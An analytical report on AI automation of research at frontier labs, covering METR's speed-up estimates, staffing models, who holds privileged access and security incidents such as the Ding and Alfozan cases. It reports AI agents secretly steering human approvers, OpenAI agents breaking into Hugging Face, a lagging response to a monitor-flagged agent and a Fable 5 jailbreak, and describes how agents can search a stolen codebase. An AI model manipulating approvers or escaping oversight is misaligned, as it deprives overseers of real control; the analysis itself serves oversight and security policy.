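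To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when its own staff had taken a bad detour, and asked models for the next step. Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for a model from six months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only moments when people got it wrong, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall. A fair comparison would also need moments when the researcher was right and the model would have suggested something worse.

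### Speed of progress

A lab's speed of progress is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because it depends on everything that goes into research, including chips, staff and luck. METR had unusual access when it assessed Anthropic. It worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and efficiency gains, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

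METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, which Anthropic maintains, and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

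Much of the evidence for this comes from models that the public can't use. Infobae explains that Anthropic's estimate, published with a model called Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one sudden jump with the Mythos model and no other change in the rate of progress.

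METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress has doubled and the effects are additive, then without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

A new technique can also speed up AI development without agents having done the research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. The first reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they can't explain all of the later doubling.

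METR also cautioned that its index may exaggerate the general improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the other direction, METR (2026) had observed in July that measures of output lag behind, because a better research method shows up only once a lab has trained a model with it. Including unreleased models shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

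### How productivity relates to speed

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little thought, and a twelvefold gain for each employee doesn't necessarily speed up the company twelvefold, because employees share the same chips and wait for the same training runs.

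Estimates differ on how much individual productivity would have to rise to double the speed of AI progress. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent thought that Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, or about 40-fold if the survey was right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is far too high and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. It interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about eightfold.

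METR's later finding supports Redwood's conversion. If AI caused most of the doubling, Anthropic's conversion implies that staff became tens of times as productive, far more than they themselves claim. Redwood's conversion requires a real gain of only around fivefold, which would make the staff's answer of 12 a fairly ordinary exaggeration.

Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. A lab can therefore double its speed while its researchers stay closely involved.

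### Has Anthropic accepted the doubling?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating the company's research, so Anthropic has had to assess how much AI is speeding up its work. Its February 2026 Risk Report judged the risk from automated research to be low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected that Anthropic's staff survey was too small, that the survey questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the case relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published.

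In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its risk rating at "low" but with less confidence than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

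The company's estimates have risen since. Mowshowitz writes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the Haiku figure of 1.7 followed. On 2 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach the threshold in its policy. Three days later, after METR's report came out, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised that Anthropic would analyse its own pace. Anthropic has therefore moved most of the way from its August position to the doubling, though McCandlish did not endorse that figure.

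Outsiders can't check METR's work in any detail because Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In other words, the causes of the speed-up are themselves algorithmic insights, and every assessor who verifies them also learns them.

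Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies but gets free access to their models. Its researchers also disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence. Their estimate is still the best available, because they saw far more than any other outsider and explained which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

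### Which figures bear on access

The share of code that Claude writes has almost no bearing on who needs access. An engineer who reviews and merges Claude's code has to read it, so they need the same permission as an engineer who wrote it. Agent hours indicate how much work is done under agents' permissions, but that work doesn't remove anyone else's permissions.

Speed matters indirectly, because secrets lose their value sooner when research moves faster. It can also be compared with Dean's forecast, which put research at twice its normal speed in December 2026, just before the large cuts in the number of insiders. METR's estimate for October is about the same, although it measures improvement in models from all causes.

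Task success is the measure most directly relevant to access, provided that the agent succeeds without help from someone who holds the permission in question. When an agent gets stuck on a training run, the person who helps it may have to read the logs and the code. OpenAI counts a session as having an intervention whether the researcher clarified the request or told the agent exactly which line to fix. Someone who only clarifies requests could work without access to the code. Unless OpenAI reports the two kinds of intervention separately, no one can tell from its figures how many of its researchers could give up that access.

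The AL4 share is also useful because it covers work in which a person makes a high-level request and approves the result, which is roughly how people would have to work if they no longer held the dangerous permissions themselves. But it also doesn't measure how closely people check the agent's work. A supervisor at AL4 may read every line of the agent's code before approving it, or may look only at a graph.

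### What nobody counts

Toner and colleagues found the evidence on automated research insufficient and almost entirely dependent on what companies chose to release. Some experts at their workshop expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, while others expected a plateau. New data might not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks good ideas are the bottleneck will not be persuaded by a further rise in the share of code written by AI.

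The companies have published much more since that workshop, and most of the figures in the table date from after it. Disclosure remains voluntary, and each company uses its own measures. OpenAI doesn't report automation levels, for example, so nobody can compare its 5.7 agent-workdays with Anthropic's 26 per cent. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

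*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a broader set of metrics for companies to track, including how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, how they split spending between people and computing, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. The paper recommends that companies share some of this information only with auditors or governments, since it may be commercially sensitive.

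Three of these proposals relate closely to access. Records of researchers' time could show whether people still read code and debug experiments or mostly write requests. A count of researchers would show whether the research staff is shrinking, but staff size and restrictions on researchers' access can change independently. The third proposal is a list of the permissions AI systems hold, which Chan and colleagues consider one of the easiest places for a company to start.

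A list of agents' permissions would need a matching list for people. Suppose a lab lets an agent delete files and restart jobs on its computing cluster, work that 40 administrators did before. If 35 of them lose the permission, the lab has six insiders with that access: five people and the agent. If all 40 keep it, the lab has 41, one more than before it automated the work. The share of code, the agent hours, the success rate and the speed of research could be identical in both cases.

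None of the published figures includes such a count of people. Publishing one would reveal very little to a competitor. A lab could in principle get the count from its account management system, though the NSA's trouble with its own count suggests this may be harder than it sounds.

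## Has automation reduced the need for people so far?

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its stock market filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its workforce grew more than fivefold in roughly the same period that Claude took over most of its coding.

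Those 5,300 people include sales staff and lawyers, so the total doesn't show how many have privileged access. Neither OpenAI's September account of its research nor the review of company disclosures by Pistillo and colleagues mentions a lab that has cut the number of people with access because of automation. This is partly because agents have taken over some kinds of research work much more completely than others.

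### What agents have taken over

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into execution (doing the work), review (checking it) and decision-making. They split decision-making into direction-setting (choosing questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse if wrong).

Agents now do most of the execution. They write research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the rewards used to train new models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Such work usually takes two to three days.

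People whose job was to make such repairs could, in principle, give up their access to the cluster, though this engineer still needed access to pass on to Claude. Automation can also spread access to new people, because a coding agent gives employees who can't program a use for permission to change the company's software. Non-engineers at Anthropic increasingly write and deploy code, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

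Agents have taken over some kinds of review more than others. AI does nearly all the monitoring for harmful behaviour. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. From the rate of flags, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million such records a week, so people read at most one in a million. These figures cover only dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who read an agent's code before accepting it. Anthropic also has Claude check every proposed code change, but the company found that this check would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The Next Web reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

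Safety review needs few people, but they need broad access. A flagged record can contain anything an agent was working on, including a new training method, and the investigator has to be able to read it. Someone also needs the power to stop a training run quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A lab also needs spare reviewers for emergencies. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team reading 50 a week would take almost two years to get through them. The team could presumably work faster in a crisis, but nobody knows whether that would be fast enough.

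People still set most of the direction of research, although agents have begun to make the smaller choices. In a safety research project that Anthropic described in April 2026, people chose the problem, and nine agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared the results. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the project targeted. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week.

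People who choose which problems to work on next have to know which methods have worked so far, and that is the knowledge a competitor would most like to steal. They therefore need at least as much access to algorithmic insights as before, and may need more, since each can now direct more projects at once.

Authorisation has changed least. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still approve the most consequential steps. But Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. An approver who sees only an agent's recommendation may not really be making the decision. To judge the recommendation independently, the approver would need to see the underlying results, which takes more access than signing off does. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain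 decisions but has not said which ones.

### Why the remaining human steps set the pace

When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. This is the idea behind Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who wrote about the limits of faster computing in 1967. If work that takes up a share *a* of a job's time becomes *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/[(1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*] times as fast. Kwa's calculation about coding used this formula.

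Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents take over work that used to fill 90 of them. If the agents are ten times as fast as people, their part takes nine days and the project takes 19. If they are a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, and people's work accounts for ten of those days. Even infinitely fast agents would then save less than one more day, while cutting people's work from ten days to five would save five.

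A lab in this position can add people or automate more of the steps that people do. Adding people works for code review, which a team can divide up, but not for a single decision about which model to train. It also means giving more people access. Automating the steps means giving fewer people access, but the lab loses the human checks. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards automation, because each step they automate speeds up research more than the last.

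In Anthropic's staffing study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that Claude sessions spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for people. They call human attention the bottleneck for agents' output. If people always replied instantly, the same sessions would take a fifth as long.

That doesn't mean research would go five times as fast, because an employee can run several agents at once and leave some idle without holding anything up. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80 per cent figure is better evidence of people's continued close involvement than of how much time the company loses.

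People now spend much of their time managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Business Today reports that the share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Hochstein sees this as an example of an old finding from research on safety-critical systems, that automation changes people's work without necessarily reducing it.

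### How many people would a lab need?

A simple model shows how the same amount of automation could lead to a small staff or a large one:

People needed = *N* × [(1 − *a*) + *a* × *s*] × *g*

Here *N* is the number of people before automation and *a* is the share of the work that agents take over. The supervision rate, *s*, is the number of hours people spend overseeing work that would once have taken them one hour. The last term, *g*, is the volume of work relative to the volume before automation. The values below are illustrative, with *N* set to 1,000.

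| Share of work agents do (*a*) | Supervision rate (*s*) | People needed if volume stays the same (*g* = 1) | People needed if volume grows fivefold (*g* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 550 | 2,750 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 190 | 950 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 109 | 545 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 20 | 100 |

In the second row, agents do nine-tenths of the work. The rest is enough work for 100 people, and another 90 supervise the agents. If the lab wants only as much research as before, it needs these 190 people. The other 810 leave or move to different jobs, and the lab can revoke their permissions.

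If the lab uses its agents to do five times as much research, it needs 950 people, about 500 to do the work that agents can't and 450 to supervise. Its staff is then almost the same size as before automation, and perhaps so is the number of people with access. Above roughly 5.3 times the original research volume, the lab needs more people than it had before automation.

There are good reasons to expect the amount of work to grow. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that as models improve, "more work becomes worth doing", and gives the company's own research team as an example. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than before. When agents began answering researchers' technical questions, one team stopped holding office hours and turned to improving other systems.

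Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which makes them about ten times as productive. In the model, that means agents do 90 per cent of the work unsupervised and volume grows tenfold, so the lab still needs 1,000 people. A month later Amodei argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, so he evidently doesn't expect growth to make up for automation everywhere.

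A shortage of chips could limit that growth. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies. They imagined that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would have to wait for computing power. Five people's guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but their reasoning matters for staffing because once a lab can't run any more experiments, further automation reduces the number of people it needs. Anthropic doesn't intend to stay at any such limit for long. It has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the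 head-spinning numbers*.

The supervision rate of 0.1 is probably too low for today's labs. Most of Anthropic's research was still at AL3 in August, under people's close direction, so the first row of the table may be more accurate. On the other hand, the model assumes that the work left to people grows as fast as everything else, but a chief scientist may be able to choose among 50 proposals almost as quickly as among ten. If the work left to people stayed the same while agents' work grew fivefold, the lab in the second row would need 550 people instead of 950.

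The model also includes only the number of jobs, not how much access each employee has. A supervisor who oversees work that ten people used to do may need access to all ten of their projects. A lab with 190 employees could then have fewer insiders than before, but each would know far more.

### Who Anthropic is hiring

Anthropic's recent history looks most like the case in which the amount of work grows faster than automation saves labor. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, according to Mint's figures. Its workforce tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Revenue is a poor measure of research, but these figures show how a company can need far fewer people for each unit of work and still hire thousands.

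The number of technical hires has also risen, but a smaller share of them are junior. Since early 2025, junior staff have fallen from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of all technical employees. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. This is the most direct evidence that automation has reduced the need for people at a frontier lab. It means the lab has grown less than it otherwise would have, so fewer people have received access.

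The survey records what managers believe about their own decisions, and a company that triples in size might change its mix of staff anyway. Two of the study's four authors are Anthropic economists, and the company published it shortly before a planned stock market listing, when it had good reason to show investors how productive AI makes its staff. Outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian.

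Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company was recruiting more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* explains that senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments and now use Claude. The lab no longer has to give junior employees access just to run someone else's experiments, but it is hiring more senior researchers, who tend to know the most about how its models work.

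Anthropic's growth doesn't show what will happen at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because a lab whose research volume grew more slowly could automate to the same degree and end up with a smaller staff.

### The 100-person company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets out three possible futures, The Next Web reports. In the second, AI does much of the work of developing AI while people still set the direction, and companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations of 100,000. No frontier lab operates at anything like that ratio today.

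The staffing model's main example has 190 people for every 1,000 people's worth of work. To reduce that to one person, the lab would have to automate more than 99.9 per cent of the work, because at 99.9 per cent the remaining work would take up all of that person's time and leave none for supervising agents. The lab would also have to stop checking nearly everything the agents did.

Even with agents that capable, a lab could keep thousands of employees and take on far more research. If it shrank to 100 employees, they would still set its research direction, so they would need to know which methods worked.

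## How do AI labs restrict their own employees now?

By mid-2025, when people still did most of OpenAI's research, the company had closed some projects to most of its staff. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes a system called "tenting", in which employees can see or discuss a sensitive project only after the company has "read them in". Even senior staff who help run one project may know nothing about another. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans and moved sensitive work, including its reasoning model o1, to isolated, offline systems.

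Tenting is an ordinary form of compartmentalisation, and it has the usual cost. It frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, City AM reported.

OpenAI had been working on the crackdown for months but stepped it up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training one model on another's answers. Tenting can't prevent that, because anyone who can use the public model can collect its answers. But DeepSeek's release showed that a Chinese competitor was close enough to make good use of a stolen method. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any specific breach.

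### OpenAI's shared code

Tenting did not cover a lot of material. In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging platform Slack.

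OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights. One of the five people also said that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

These accounts are compatible, because a lab can restrict access to its newest training method and still reveal a lot through the shared code around it, such as the programs that prepare data or split a model across chips. Outsiders can't tell how much of the valuable material is in the separate repositories, or how many people can open them.

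In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, so every employee could have read those details. Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the hack.

In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to a Reuters source. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Hacktron said its researchers got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the monorepo.

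The company also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people told Reuters it had not done so before, even for the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had created a vulnerability.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

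Anthropic has also tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff, and it has had a similar break-in. In late October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records, which leaves it unclear whether Cathedral could read about the models.

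A few days later, OpenAI announced in a post that Cathedral's researchers would help test OpenAI's defences. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) reproduces the post. OpenAI also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings.

### How AI search changes the risk

The monorepo was complicated, which may have deterred some attackers in the past because, unlike new employees, they couldn't ask a colleague where to look. For example, the training code for a new model might sit under a codename, use functions from a dozen other folders and take its settings from a file with an unhelpful name.

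An AI agent can navigate a lab's code using only the files themselves. If an intruder asks it for the lab's latest training improvements, it can list the folders that changed most recently, search them for terms such as "reward" or "learning rate", and trace each function to the file that defines it. It can then compare the old and new code and explain the difference in plain English.

Suppose a repository contains 500,000 files. An engineer who spent two minutes on each would need about eight working years to read them all. A hundred agents that divided the files among themselves and spent ten seconds on each would need about 14 hours, and a good search would let them skip most of the files.

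AI search can therefore increase the number of people who pose a serious risk without changing anyone's permissions. An engineer with access to a monorepo might always have met Dean's definition of a privileged employee but been unlikely to find the right page. With an agent, the same engineer could find it in an afternoon.

Separate repositories are a good defence as long as the agent can open only what its user can open. If a company gives its internal assistant broader permissions than the employees who use it, the assistant may reveal documents that those employees cannot open.

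### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, the Chinese national whose arrest Aschenbrenner mentioned in 2024, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors have given totals ranging from more than 500 files to more than 1,000.

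Prosecutors said that Ding was in talks around June 2022 to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he later founded his own company in China, and that one of its documents promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google ID card so that he would appear to be at the office.

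In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

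Tenting would not have kept Ding away from files he needed for his job, though it might have limited how many he could reach. Monitoring had a better chance of stopping him, because he spent almost a year moving confidential files to a personal account. Fingerprint scans would have prevented the trick with the identification card.

The sentence also suggests that the threat of prison is a weaker deterrent than Aschenbrenner hoped. Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the offence was.

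### The OpenAI engineer

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which says that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there. Prosecutors allege that he installed the recorder two days before it was found. They also say that OpenAI executives met government officials in that room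 around the same time, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

According to court filings, Alfozan prepared with an AI tool that OpenAI provides to its employees, using it to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The complaint also describes questions to a productivity tool about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. Each fact might have seemed harmless on its own, but an assistant can combine them into a list of which rooms to bug and when.

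Prosecutors say someone used a chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife to research how to build and encrypt the recorder. They also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings on his computer, sorted by date and renamed by subject, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If the allegations are true, AI helped one person scout the building, design the device and process hundreds of audio files, which might once have taken a small team.

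Whether the case involves espionage is still in dispute. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later, they wrote that many of the recordings contained discussions of possible trade secrets.

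Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory.

Keeping a project in a separate repository and limiting who knows about it won't keep it secret if an employee can plant a recorder where those people meet. Executives also use such rooms to discuss matters that may never appear in the code, such as which projects to fund. A lab would have to control who can enter those rooms as strictly as it controls access to its files.

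### The June 2026 export controls

Tenting reduces access project by project. In June 2026 the US government took access away from a whole category of employees in one evening.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including those in the United States, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

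Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them. Its other models remained available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

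The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access. The decision applied only to those two models, so the government could impose similar controls on another lab's next model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality.

Sudden cuts in access are rare, and this one was a chance to learn how much a lab loses when some of its staff can't use its best system. Anthropic published its statement on the day of the order, too early to describe any effect on research. Homeland Security News Wire published its article after the controls ended, but the article doesn't discuss how many employees lost access or how their work changed.

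METR's figures for Anthropic's speed can't show how much losing access slowed the company's research. For illustration, if 30 per cent of the research staff lost access and worked 20 per cent more slowly for 18 days, the company would lose about one day's research output (6 per cent of 18 days), assuming everyone's work counts equally. An index that measures progress over a year would not reveal such a small loss.

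Anthropic could measure the order's effect by comparing the work of its foreign and American staff before, during and after the order. The result would apply only to the loss of the newest models, because the foreign staff could still use Anthropic's older ones. The order covered two models and didn't by itself stop them from discussing training methods with colleagues.

Under the trust displacement that Shlegeris and Dean have in mind, employees lose dangerous permissions but can still ask an AI to do the work. The June order took away that option for Anthropic's foreign employees. Such an order would cause much more trouble at a lab that relied on its agents for nearly all its research, because employees who couldn't use the agents would have little left to do.

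### Vetting foreign staff

The order revived an older worry in the industry that the government would bar foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. Administration officials had earlier considered such a ban, Homeland Security News Wire reports, citing The Information. A June executive order omitted it after companies objected.

About a week before the letter to Anthropic, the government issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. This could let a lab make checks it can't make alone, such as asking an intelligence agency whether an applicant has hidden ties to a foreign state.

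Homeland Security News Wire argues that the government should publish clear rules for vetting foreign employees according to the risk of their roles. It gives priority to employees with access to unreleased models, model weights, source code or evaluations. For example, an employee who tests whether a model can help design a biological weapon may see export-controlled information, even if the model isn't export-controlled.

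Vetting by role fits the known cases better than a ban on foreign staff. Ding and Alfozan were both lawful permanent residents, whom US export rules generally don't treat as foreign persons, so a ban using that definition would have left their access in place. Banning all foreign nationals would have covered both men but also excluded many researchers who posed no risk.

A check at the time of hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files about three years after he joined Google. To catch him, Google would have had to repeat the check or watch for signs such as an undisclosed job offer. Alfozan had no criminal record, but prosecutors say he was in contact with the Saudi royal throughout 2025 and 2026. An interviewer who asked about foreign contacts might have learned of this if he had answered honestly. But such contact is not a crime, and a lab would still have had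 to decide whether to hire him.

### How the 2025 forecast compares with events

Dean published his forecast in April 2025, so its expectations for that year and 2026 can now be compared with events.

| What Dean expected | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Competition from DeepSeek's open models makes security less of a priority in 2025 | OpenAI tightened security after DeepSeek's January 2025 release |
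| No major change in office and employee security through 2026 | OpenAI was using tenting and fingerprint scans by mid-2025, and moved engineers to security in August 2026 |
| About 2,000 people at the leading lab can read its best recent ideas | No lab has published a count |
| Leading labs protect their weights at SL3 in 2026 | OpenAI says its weights aren't in the monorepo, which doesn't establish a security level |
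| The government steps in during 2027, after China steals a model | The government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 over a jailbreak |

Dean reasoned that a lab has less worth stealing when freely available models are nearly as good as its own. OpenAI instead reacted as if a strong competitor made its remaining secrets more valuable.

Dean predicted the results of labs' security more accurately than the effort they would put into it. He doubted that labs would do enough in 2026 to stop small amounts of information from leaking to an attacker with $1 million. His test for protecting algorithmic insights allows at most one kilobyte to leak from the ten most important kilobytes of the past month. A person can say a kilobyte of text aloud in little more than a minute. The recorder at OpenAI was in place for about two days before anyone found it. If someone in the room had explained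 a new training method during that time, the lab could have failed Dean's test even with perfect control over its files.

The known cases can't show whether Dean's estimate that 1 per cent of privileged employees would be compromised by the end of 2026 is right. Successful spies don't appear in court records, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying. Recording meetings he had no right to attend would not by itself make him a compromised employee under Dean's definition, which counts only people with authorised access to important secrets.

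None of the restrictions so far depended on automation, which Dean expects to make large cuts in access possible only from 2027. OpenAI adopted tenting before agents did much of its research, amid fears of espionage and competition from China. OpenAI moved engineers to security soon after the break-ins of July 2026, and Anthropic cut off its foreign staff's access because the government ordered it to.

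So far, automation has mainly given labs more reason to restrict access, because agents can search a stolen codebase and help people break into a company. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses in its systems, which may make them harder to break into but doesn't take any permissions away from employees.

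## How would a lab be organised if only a small group had access?

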